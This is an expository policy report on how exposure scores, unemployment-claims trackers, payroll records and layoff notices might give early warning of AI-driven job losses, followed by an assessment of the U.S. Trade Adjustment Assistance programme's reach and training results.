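A high exposure score may not lead to job loss, partly because demand can grow. Suppose AI halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return, and the price falls. If clients order 20% more returns, accountants need 40% fewer hours. If clients order twice as many, the hours stay the same, and if they order two and a half times as many, the hours rise by 25%. The accountant's exposure score is the same in all three cases.

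An average can also hide how exposure is spread within a job. An occupation scores 0.5 if an AI model alone could speed up half its tasks and do nothing for the rest, or if AI could speed up every task but only with extra software. Employers still need someone for the other half of the work in the first case, but may need far fewer people in the second once the software exists. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which employment may fall only after AI has reached every task in a job.

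Employers can also move tasks between people. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI starts doing a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that worker some of the others' work and dismisses one of the less skilled workers. The dismissed worker's occupation may have a low exposure score, in which case a monitor that tracked only highly exposed occupations would miss a job loss caused by AI.

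Employers also adopt technology at different speeds. In the Eloundou ratings, authorizing drug refills and informing pharmacies counts as a fully exposed task, but Anthropic had not seen Claude used for it. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that legal limits, special software and the need for human checks can delay such uses. Two pharmacies could have the same potential exposure for years before either changed how it worked.

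### Scores from 2023

The potential exposure scores in the Bureau's categories are based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. Language models have improved greatly since then, and many now work as agents that complete long series of steps. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that policy research still relies heavily on the 2023 scores, often without mentioning the limitations that Eloundou and her co-authors stated.

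Old scores may give the wrong ranking if AI has improved more at some tasks than at others, and there are signs that it has. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) describes a new measure based on ratings by three recent models. Its correlation with the Eloundou score is above 0.9 across all tasks, but only about 0.4 among those that remain after the models screen out physical work. Both measures rate a roofer as less exposed than an office worker, but they often differ on which office work is most exposed. They differ partly because the new measure rates whether AI could learn a task through trial, error and reward, which the Eloundou score does not.

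Newer models don't necessarily make exposure scores more reliable. Lund and colleagues describe work by Yin and others, who applied Eloundou's rules using versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on which model did the rating. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports that older models rated tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors, and that models disagreed most about administrative and clerical duties. Clerks and secretaries make up most of the workers with high exposure and little capacity to adapt, so mistakes in rating these duties could do the most harm.

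Lund and colleagues favour measures that researchers can update. One example is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real remote-work projects and counts how many they complete to an acceptable standard. In its first round, in 2025, the best agents completed only 2.5%. That figure is now old, but researchers can repeat the test with new agents. The index measures what AI can do, so even a high score would not show that employers had cut jobs.

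### What adoption and automation data add

Officials can't use a fixed exposure score to predict when job losses will happen, because the score is the same every month. Adoption data change over time and can show which industries have started to use the technology. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined potential exposure with the share of each industry's job advertisements in which employers ask for AI skills. Since language models arrived, the chance of finding work has fallen more for unemployed people from jobs with high exposure and high adoption than for other groups. The risk of losing such a job has changed little by comparison.

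Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board estimate that language models have raised the long-run unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 320,000 people in a workforce of 160 million. The estimate is very uncertain, and job-finding among the affected workers has recently shown signs of recovery. Even so, the combined measure captures people's trouble finding their next job, which layoff figures would miss.

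Job advertisements for AI skills are an imperfect sign of automation. A bank that hires machine-learning engineers may be building a new product, while a call centre can buy a finished AI system without hiring any specialists. However, Ahn and Carollo's measure closely follows a Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use.

Records of actual use can help separate automation from assistance, as Anthropic's weighting tries to do. Every 10 extra points of coverage on Anthropic's measure is associated with 0.6 percentage points less employment growth to 2034 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, a slight relationship that the Eloundou score alone doesn't show. But the projections are partly judgements about what technology will do, so this comparison mostly tests one set of expectations against another and can't show that the workers concerned lost their jobs.

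An exposure score based on usage records also depends partly on who the product's customers are. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its use by businesses. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

Yin and Ogut repeated their employment analysis with ten sets of usage data. The estimated effect of exposure after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9, and its sign changed when they switched from consumer to business use of Claude. Adjusting the data to match the real workforce shrank the estimate based on Claude by 93%, leaving it indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft Copilot shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant.

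The choice of data could also change where much of the aid goes. For a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, Yin and Ogut found that a ranking based on platform use would send 39% of the money to occupations that a ranking adjusted to the workforce would not identify as exposed. Some workers may barely appear in usage records because their employers have been slow to adopt AI, and others because AI has already taken over their work, so they no longer use it on the job. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) recommends using potential and observed exposure together, since slow adoption can make AI look less capable than it is.

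Evidence that AI has replaced a task doesn't establish that it has replaced a worker. In the business surveys that Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite, about 27% of firms using AI said it had taken over tasks from workers. Yet roughly 95% of firms reported no net effect on headcount, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. A warning system needs data on what those firms did afterwards, including whether they stopped replacing people who left.

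### A test that could show predictive value

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) argues that researchers have to show that an exposure score is valid instead of assuming it. For a warning system, the most convincing test would be to fix the scores first and compare them with what happens later. The Bureau's categories of August 2026 would be suitable, because nobody can now adjust them to fit what happens in 2027 and 2028. Researchers should also choose the outcomes in advance, or they could search through many measures until one happened to match.

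Exposure scores would also have to improve on a simpler forecast made without them. Massenkoff and McCrory note that official occupational projections have usually got the direction right but added little to what extending past trends would predict. A fair test would compare a forecast based on each occupation's past job losses, its workers' education and how sharply its employment usually falls when interest rates rise or the economy weakens with a second forecast that adds exposure to the same information.

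Suppose officials want to identify the 83 occupations, about a tenth of the Bureau's 831, in which job loss will rise most over two years. A random list of 83 would contain about eight of them. Suppose a list based on past trends caught 25. If adding exposure scores raised that number to 40, the scores would clearly be worth using, but if it raised the number only to 26, officials could do almost as well without them. These results are invented, but they illustrate why a correlation between exposure and job loss is not enough to show that the scores are useful.

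Researchers could run the same comparison on the years before language models, when exposure scores should have made little difference to the forecast. If the scores improved the forecast just as much for 2012 to 2014, they would be identifying occupations that are vulnerable to job loss for other reasons. Such scores could still help target support for workers at risk of losing their jobs for any reason, but they would not be useful for counting jobs lost to AI.

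The greatest obstacle to testing the scores is the outcome data. The unemployment records that Frank, Ahn and Moro used divide all work into just 22 broad groups, so programmers and network technicians are counted together. Employment counts are available for detailed occupations but can hide displacement. The test therefore requires individual records, like those needed to repeat the trade study by occupation, with new entrants counted separately. To connect the losses to AI, Frank and his 2026 co-authors also want data that link workers to employers and show which employers have adopted language models.

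## What payroll, hiring and benefit-claims data reveal early

Data on layoffs, hiring and job searches can show when AI-exposed occupations begin to shrink. Two American sources now provide such data by occupation within weeks. Unemployment insurance claims in California show no statewide surge in layoffs of exposed workers, while national payroll records show that young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen far behind. Both findings can be right, because employers have mostly cut back by hiring fewer beginners, which unemployment claims don't record.

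### How California's tracker works

California was the first state to sort unemployment insurance claims by AI exposure. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), published by the California Policy Lab, a University of California research centre, uses records from the state's employment department. Applicants choose the occupation of their last job from a list. The Lab matches each occupation to an exposure score and counts those in the top quarter as highly exposed. This group includes software developers and customer service representatives, while heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter. Each month the Lab publishes the number of initial claims from each group, with breakdowns by age, education, industry and region.

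One version of the tracker uses potential exposure, with a cutoff of 0.49. The other uses an early measure of observed exposure, based on how often people used Claude for an occupation's tasks in December 2024 and January 2025. The two scores correlate at 0.55 across occupations, so workers who are highly exposed on one score often aren't on the other.

California's claims records use an old classification with far fewer occupations than the AI-exposure scores cover, so Hyman and colleagues had to average the scores. One category, for computing and record-keeping work, includes bookkeeping clerks, who score 0.80, and stock clerks, who score 0.18. Its employment-weighted average is 0.53, which is above the cutoff, so a stock clerk whose claim is recorded in this category counts as highly exposed to AI. Claimants also report their own occupations, and nobody verifies them.

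The figures come out about two weeks after the month ends. The October 2026 data appeared on 12 November, and the November data are due on 17 December. But the Lab's main figures are three-month averages, which delays the signal further. If monthly claims jumped from 50,000 to 65,000 and stayed there, the average would be only 55,000 in the first month and would not reach 65,000 until the third.

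In October, the seasonally adjusted average fell from about 50,500 claims to 49,800 for occupations with high potential exposure, and from about 65,800 to 64,500 for those with high observed exposure. The Lab considers both changes normal fluctuations. Seasonal adjustment can reverse the direction of a change. In September, unadjusted claims from occupations with high potential exposure fell by 4.4%, but the Lab reported a modest increase after adjustment.

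### Where claims rose

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers through May 2026. Occupations with high potential exposure accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, an increase that was not statistically significant. The trend also looked flat when they used Anthropic's newer exposure measure from March 2026.

Claims rose among graduates. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, about 13,000 people a month with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations filed a claim. By July 2023 the number was above 22,000, and in May 2026 it was still about 16,000. Claims from highly exposed workers in San Francisco and Silicon Valley rose by more than 50% and remained higher than in the rest of the state. Claims followed a similar pattern in the information and professional services industries.

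These increases are hard to attribute to AI. Claims from graduates peaked only eight months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues think the first rise mostly reflected such post-pandemic changes. They find the continued high level of claims in 2025 and 2026 harder to explain without AI.

Among graduates, benefit claims from more and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. Hyman and colleagues found no such earlier divergence between highly exposed workers in the Bay Area and those elsewhere in California, so they put more weight on that comparison. But the Bay Area also has many of the technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the aftermath of that hiring. It also yields only one figure per group each month,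 so there is no way to calculate a standard error and judge how much of the gap is due to chance.

If an official had decided in 2022 to raise an alarm when claims from exposed graduates rose by half, the alarm would have gone off by mid-2023. It would have correctly identified a group that was losing jobs, but AI probably wasn't the cause.

### The test on six layoffs

To check whether the tracker can detect layoffs caused by AI, Hyman and colleagues chose six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned dates from the employers' layoff notices and counted benefit claims from those companies' workers. About 100 people a week filed claims before the layoffs. The number jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks. Highly exposed workers filed a disproportionate share of the claims. After allowing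 for normal turnover, the researchers estimate that about 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks.

This is good evidence that many white-collar workers use unemployment insurance, which some observers had doubted. It doesn't show how often the tracker would raise a false alarm, because the test included no layoffs with causes other than AI. If a software company dismissed staff after losing a large contract, claims would also jump, and many would come from workers highly exposed to AI because software companies employ so many of them. A fuller test would include such layoffs and check whether they look different from AI layoffs in the tracker's figures.

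The researchers also knew which companies to look at. At the same claiming rate, a layoff of 1,000 people would produce 580 claims over ten weeks, or about 250 a month. Even if every claimant had a highly exposed occupation, this would raise the statewide figure by only 0.5%, less than October's ordinary fall of 700. To raise the figure by 10%, employers would have to lay off roughly 8,600 more highly exposed workers every month. An official who followed only the statewide total could easily miss several large AI layoffs, so the regional and industry breakdowns matter.

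The claims gave these workers no advance warning, and about 42% had not claimed benefits within ten weeks. Some people don't claim because they find another job quickly, leave the labour force or don't know they can. Self-employed people usually can't claim, so a freelance translator whose clients switch to AI would not appear in the tracker.

Even a perfect count of layoffs would not show what caused them. California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* states that no existing dataset can definitively show whether AI caused a particular job loss.

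### Fewer jobs for beginners

The clearest sign of trouble in occupations exposed to AI comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use ADP, the largest American payroll provider. It sorts occupations into fifths by potential exposure and follows employment by age from ChatGPT's release to June 2026.

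Since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, because there are now 89 workers for every 100 in November 2022 instead of 110. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

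Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so most of this doesn't show in the totals. Employment across all ages grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Monthly changes in the total are too small to be much use as a warning. Richardson reports in ADP Research's *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. A month before, Richardson had reported a fall of 0.2%.

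The difference in employment between young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI comes from hiring, not from workers leaving or losing their jobs more often. Since 2022, young people's departure rate has fallen at least as much in the more exposed occupations as in the less exposed ones.

When hiring slows, people looking for a first job don't appear in benefit-claims data. Slower hiring may also reduce later claims, because employers have fewer junior staff to lay off. Young people who lose a job often haven't worked long enough or earned enough to qualify, and others don't know they can claim. California Policy Lab leaves claimants aged 16 to 25 off its age chart because there are too few for a reliable trend, although their figures are in the data file. The tracker is therefore weakest for the age group in which the payroll records show the largest gap.

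The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure the share of each occupation's AI use that was automation. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where this share was one standard deviation higher. The association weakened steadily with age. Where people mainly used AI to assist their own work, young workers' employment showed no such decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better.

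### How solid is the 19%?

The table compares employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. The result is much weaker after an adjustment for education.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
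| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for the graduate share halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. Whether that weakens the evidence that AI caused the gap depends on why the graduate share matters. AI may be best at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the graduate share partly measures AI's effect, and adjusting for it removes some of that effect from the estimate. But if the pandemic harmed students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

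Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also grouped occupations by their share of graduates. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with fairly small differences by AI exposure, which suggests a general problem for graduates. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which a weak graduate market can't easily explain. Both AI and a weak graduate market may well have contributed.

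Another problem is that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, but that gain had disappeared by November 2022. Relative employment then fell by about another 17 points, whereas a mere correction of the pandemic boom should have stopped once the gain was gone.

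The gap also looks smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew only 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. The payroll sample showed a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points. The results differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey found faster growth in exposed jobs. Changes to the survey's population weights may account for some of the difference between the sources.

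The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it follows the same firms over time. If new businesses hire the young people whom established firms turn away, the sample won't include those jobs, so the 19% figure is best read as a finding about established employers. The evidence for some decline is stronger than the evidence for that figure, because Census Bureau research by Tucker, cited by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records.

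The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll figures every month. As of October 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen over the past year by 5.4% among young women and 3.1% among young men. In the least exposed fifth, it had fallen by 3.6% among young women and grown by 1.1% among young men. Much of the past year's decline among young women was therefore not specific to exposed occupations.

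### Finding a job and changing jobs

Data on layoffs and hiring at particular firms don't show what happens to people after they lose a job. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, interviews the same people several times, so researchers can see who moves between employment and unemployment. Using this survey, Ahn and Carollo concluded that exposed workers' difficulties came mostly from taking longer to find work.

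Unemployment can rise this way without any extra layoffs. In a simple model with only employed and unemployed people, the unemployment rate settles at

unemployment rate = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

Among workers with high exposure in high-adoption industries, an average of 0.7% of those with jobs became unemployed each month from 2012 to 2026, and 22.9% of those without jobs found one. These rates imply an unemployment rate of about 3.0%. If the job-finding rate fell to, say, 18%, unemployment would rise to about 3.7% even if the risk of losing a job stayed the same.

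Unemployment among these workers, who make up about a quarter of the labour force, rose by almost one percentage point between the end of 2022 and May 2026. It rose by 0.4 points among workers with low exposure in low-adoption industries. The increase was largest, at 1.4 points, in occupations such as software development and data entry, where AI could speed up at least three-quarters of the tasks. These occupations account for only 4% of the labour force.

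People with jobs also became less likely to move to another employer, and the decline was steepest in the most exposed occupations. In the China shock, well-paid workers often protected themselves by leaving before the mass layoffs. A fall in job-switching could mean that fewer workers can leave threatened jobs in time.

From about 2025, the most exposed workers who stayed with their employer also reported changes in their duties more often than others did. Employers may be giving them different work instead of dismissing them, or reorganizing jobs before cutting some. Researchers could find out which is more common by following the same workers for longer.

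The household survey is too small for detailed monthly monitoring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found it very noisy for young workers in particular occupations, and Ahn and Carollo's charts average twelve months of data. The survey also has no recorded occupation for about 55% of new entrants to the labour force (people looking for their first job), so Ahn and Carollo had to estimate their exposure from workers with similar characteristics.

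One study measured demand for labour using the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. The survey reports vacancies by industry but not by occupation, so the study used online job advertisements to divide each industry's vacancies among occupations. By this estimate, vacancies per unemployed person have been below their pre-pandemic level since 2023 for highly exposed workers, but have largely returned to that level for less exposed workers.

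### Notices before the layoff

Layoff notices are the only one of these sources that regularly identifies job losses before they happen. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, notes that employers typically file them 60 days before a mass layoff. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024), in *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss*, counted the workers covered by notices in each state. Increases in that number came before increases in initial unemployment insurance claims and the unemployment rate, and before falls in private employment. Their earlier version, *Advance Layoff Notices and Labor Market Forecasting* (2020), found the strongest effects one and two months ahead. Notices also made their forecasts of manufacturing employment substantially more accurate.

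A longer legal notice period could give workers more time. The Cleveland Fed (2024) found that New York's longer requirement gave affected workers correspondingly more notice. State laws that required more employers to give notice had no discernible effect on how many workers received it.

Layoff notices cover only a small share of layoffs, and companies that shrink by hiring less don't need to file one, so notices would have given no warning of the decline in junior jobs. Their forecasting record comes from ordinary business cycles and the pandemic, and they may predict total job losses less well if AI leads employers to make many small cuts.

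### The live sources compared

| Source | Delay | Coverage | Lead time before job loss | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | None; employers usually file 60 days ahead | Mass layoffs at larger employers | One to two months | Small cuts, slower hiring |
| California tracker | About two weeks, plus three-month averaging | Californians who claim unemployment insurance | None for the first people laid off | First-time jobseekers, the self-employed, people who don't claim |
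| Stanford payroll dashboard | Several weeks | About 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in the sample in 2022 | Unproven; slower hiring might come before layoffs | New firms, most small firms, which employers use AI |
| Current Population Survey | Weeks, but small groups need averages over many months | A national sample of households | None; it shows longer job searches afterwards | Detailed occupations, first-time jobseekers' exposure |
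| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Up to about two months | Vacancies, hires and departures by industry | Unproven; vacancies might fall before layoffs rise | Occupations |

### Separating AI from interest rates and post-pandemic cuts

Each possible cause would produce a different pattern over time. If high interest rates were holding back hiring, employment in AI-exposed occupations should recover as rates fall. If employers were only correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, the decline should end once employment in these occupations returns to its pre-pandemic level relative to other occupations. Any effect of AI should grow as more employers adopt it, and should be largest where they use it to automate work.

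Young workers' employment fits the AI explanation best. The gap kept widening after interest rates began to fall, and it grew well beyond the pandemic correction. Interest rates also don't easily explain why the gap is concentrated in occupations with more automation. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier declines.

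AI explains the evidence on layoffs less well. Benefit claims from AI-exposed graduates in California fell from 22,000 a month to 16,000 while AI was improving and spreading, which looks more like the aftermath of a hiring boom. AI is also a poor explanation for the recent recovery in job-finding and job-switching among exposed workers. Ahn and Carollo suggest this recovery may have come from employers becoming less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do.

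Interest rates remain difficult to rule out as an alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that adjusting for them barely changed the results, but their measure of each occupation's sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries. It may be a poor guide to how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies. When Frank and his co-authors accounted for interest rates in their unemployment data, no significant AI effect remained.

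Data on individual employers would help most in separating the effects of AI from those of interest rates. Suppose two insurers of similar size had the same hiring record and borrowing costs, and one began using AI to process claims. If that insurer then hired fewer clerks while the other kept hiring at the same rate, interest rates would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would need many such pairs, with several years of data from before one of the two adopted AI.

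Even this comparison could mislead. A company might adopt AI because it already planned to cut staff, or stop hiring in anticipation of AI it doesn't yet use. An insurer that adopts AI might also take customers from its rival, causing job losses at the company without AI. The results so far are mixed. Hyman and colleagues cite Danish research which found that firms adopting AI did not significantly change their employment. In the United States, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce. But those states may differ in many other ways. Researchers can't settle the matter with the payroll records, because ADP removes the firms' identities before sharing the data.

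### A combination that could warn

A realistic system would start with hiring. Fewer openings already harm young people looking for a first job, so officials don't need to wait for layoffs before paying attention. Slow hiring is a less reliable warning for older workers, because the hiring gap in the payroll data has persisted for more than three years without a matching rise in departures.

For people who already have jobs, layoff notices give the most dependable early warning. Officials could watch for notices from employers with many workers exposed to AI, then check whether benefit claims rise in the same region and industry. The job-finding rate would indicate how much help people need. A rise in claims is much less serious if laid-off programmers find comparable work within a month than if they are still looking after six months.

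Combining these data sources could give one or two months' warning of large layoffs and detect broader losses within a few months. That is enough time to organize income support and job-search help. Training courses and efforts to attract employers would come in time only if AI job losses build up over years, as the losses from Chinese imports did.

Layoff notices, benefit claims and weak hiring would also have pointed to job losses in past recessions, so agreement between them would not be evidence that AI is responsible. A decline in AI-exposed occupations would be a sign of AI's effect only if it were larger than expected from how those occupations fared in similar past downturns.

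California could fill some of the gaps with data that states already collect. The earnings records for unemployment insurance show when someone first appears on an employer's payroll, so the state could count how many young people each industry hires. These quarterly records would be slower than the tracker, but they would include people who never claim benefits. Benefit records could also show whether exposed claimants are staying on benefits longer. Hyman and colleagues linked claims to six named employers, so the state could try the same with a larger group of companies that it knows use AI, alongside similar companies that don't.

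## Why Trade Adjustment Assistance had a poor record

A warning of job losses does little good if the help that follows reaches few of the people affected. From 1962 to 2022, the main federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits. Critics said that the training didn't work, that too few people got it and that it came too late. The evidence best supports the claim that the programme reached too few people. The two most important studies of the training produced estimates of its effect that differ by tens of thousands of dollars per worker.

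### Sixty years of expansions and cuts

In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers union, proposed federal help for workers displaced by trade, but a presidential commission rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator and, as president, made it part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which offered unions adjustment assistance in return for accepting lower tariffs. To qualify, workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. According to Leibenluft, officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in roughly the first six years. The first approvals came in November 1969.

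Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. Between 1975 and 1981 they certified 1.3 million workers, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980 alone. The Reagan administration then cut payments and judged applications more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Far fewer workers applied, perhaps partly because many believed the programme no longer existed.

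Later expansions often depended on votes for trade deals. In the 1990s Congress added workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002 it extended coverage to workers at more suppliers and introduced a tax credit for health insurance and a small wage insurance scheme for older workers. Service workers became eligible in 2009, during the Great Recession, and certifications reached about 280,000 in the 2010 fiscal year.

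The last full version of the programme expired in June 2021. For a year the government ran a narrower version that excluded most service workers, as well as factory workers whose employers had moved production to countries without an American free-trade agreement, such as China. On 1 July 2022 it stopped investigating new petitions. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) reports that 1,147 petitions were waiting in March 2025, covering about 192,000 workers by the petitioners' estimates. Some workers in groups that had already been approved, including about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee, also missed out because they still had their jobs when the programme closed.

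The programme now serves only people who qualified before that date. They keep a lifetime right to training, so states must stay ready to provide it even in years when nobody asks for it. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to about $47 million in 2026, and the department has requested $28.8 million for 2027. In March 2026 Representative Linda Sánchez introduced *H.R. 7805*, a bill to restore the programme. Independent Media Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Bring Back Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2026) reports that the bill would also cover public employees whose work a state or local government outsources to a foreign company.

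### From layoff to training course

Suppose a furniture factory in Hickory closed in March 2005, and one of its machine operators claimed unemployment insurance, which lasted 26 weeks in most states. Before the operator could get trade assistance, someone had to file a petition for the whole group of workers within a year of the layoff. Three or more of the workers, the company, a union or a state job centre could file it.

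The petition went to the Department of Labor in Washington, where an investigator could demand the company's confidential sales figures, by subpoena if necessary. The operator's group qualified if imports had cut the factory's sales, if the company had moved production abroad, or if the factory supplied or bought from a firm affected in either way. Investigators usually decided within 60 days.

Certification covered everyone who lost a job at the plant from about a year before the petition until two years after the decision. The employer gave the state their names, and the state notified them. Workers could then choose a course with advice from a job centre, and the programme paid for up to two years of occupational training. After unemployment insurance ran out, the programme paid workers the same weekly amount for another 26 weeks, and for 52 weeks more if they were still in training. Those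 who took remedial courses could receive a further 26 weeks of payments.

If the union filed a petition in April 2005, the operator could have had an answer by June, with three months of ordinary unemployment benefits left. If nobody filed until February 2006, the answer might have come in April, seven months after those benefits ended.

The best data on delays come from an evaluation that the research firm Mathematica led for the Department of Labor. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) found that about half of participants began using services within six weeks of becoming eligible. But about 27% had claimed unemployment insurance more than 90 days before they became eligible. Leibenluft writes that workers often waited months or years. Months seem to have been more typical by the mid-2000s, although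 the evaluation's figures can't include people who gave up while waiting or took the first job they could find.

People who took courses spent an average of 89 weeks in the programme, 54 of them in training and most of the rest choosing a course or looking for work afterwards. Participants who found a new job did so an average of 86 weeks after claiming benefits, compared with 36 weeks for similar workers outside the programme.

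### How many workers it reached

Workers could miss out on the programme's help at every step. They first had to know that special help for trade-related job loss existed, as the Progressive Policy Institute points out. Benjamin Hyman (2018) calculates in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that petitions filed between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers and that the government approved about 63% of them. After allowing for other differences, approval was about 22 percentage points more likely when a company filed than when a state job centre did, so a worker's chances depended partly on whether the employer filed.

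Many eligible workers never took part. Schochet and colleagues put participation at about 50%, with no more than 30% in some states and over 80% in others. Hyman gives a range of 25 to 45%. The 50% estimate counts only workers who had drawn unemployment insurance, which may explain part of the difference. About half of participants received training paid for by TAA, which is roughly 25 of every 100 eligible workers if the 50% estimate is right.

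The Department of Labor says that the programme has served more than 5 million workers since 1974. That total seems to include everyone who qualified, even the many who received nothing, because about 5.2 million workers (63% of 8.2 million) qualified.

Leibenluft compares up to 2 million jobs lost to China with about 130,000 workers certified a year, which makes the programme look smaller than it was because the first figure is a total and the second is annual. Spread over ten years, 2 million losses would be 200,000 a year. Certifications came to about 65% of that, though some of those workers had lost their jobs to competition from countries other than China. But fewer than 50,000 people a year entered training, less than a quarter of the annual losses. A Hickory waitress who lost her job because the factory closed was not eligible for the programme.

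The program's reach did not improve much after imports levelled off. The Progressive Policy Institute reports that about 85,700 workers a year received benefits between 2014 and 2018.

Limited funding also restricted how many workers could train. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019) reports that the 2015 law set no ceiling on income support but capped training and job-search services at a combined $450 million a year. The Century Foundation, a think tank, puts average training costs at $13,623 per participant, compared with $2,861 in the general federal programme for displaced workers. At $13,623 each, the $450 million would have covered only about 33,000 people a year, even if states had spent all of it on training. The fund would have run out long before it met the demand from a shock on the scale of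 Chinese imports.

### Comparing participants with other jobless workers

Schochet and colleagues could not run an experiment because every eligible worker had a legal right to the help, so they compared participants with similar jobless workers who had no access to the programme. They drew participants from 26 states and matched them with other manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed unemployment insurance at about the same time. They matched on age, sex, ethnicity, previous earnings and local unemployment, and later also on education, health, union membership and years with the old employer. About 2,050 participants and 1,800 comparison workers completed a second interview, on average 51 months after their claims.

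Participants did get much more training than the comparison group. About 66% took a course, compared with 27%, and they averaged 49 weeks in education or training, compared with six. About half gained a credential, compared with a fifth. But their employment and earnings lagged behind the comparison group's, as the table shows.

| Year after claim | Weeks worked: participants | Weeks worked: others | Earnings: participants | Earnings: others |
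|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 25.5 | $3,053 | $15,728 |
| Second | 18.9 | 37.8 | $9,574 | $22,561 |
| Third | 28.1 | 37.1 | $13,548 | $20,999 |
| Fourth | 33.0 | 35.0 | $15,917 | $19,189 |

*Earnings are in 2006 dollars.*

Over the four years, participants earned about $37,000 less than non-participants. They received nearly $11,000 more in unemployment and trade benefits during the first three years, far too little to make up the difference. By the fourth year they worked almost as many weeks as non-participants but still earned about $3,300 less. A companion study estimated the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from making freer trade politically possible.

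For participants under 30, the gap in employment and earnings with their comparison group stopped being statistically significant midway through the third year, but for older workers it lasted all four years. People who trained ended up closer to their comparison group than those who only drew income support. But only 37% of occupational trainees with jobs in the fourth year were working in the occupation they had trained for. The trainees who did work in that occupation earned about as much per hour as their comparison group.

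### Comparing lenient with strict investigators

Hyman compared workers whose chances of getting assistance differed mainly by luck. Supervisors in Washington assigned petitions largely according to which investigators had time, and some investigators approved many more cases than others. Suppose two similar furniture factories close, and one petition goes to an investigator who has approved 70% of other cases while the other goes to someone who has approved 40%. The workers didn't choose their investigator, so if the first group later earns more on average, the likely reason is its better chance of approval.

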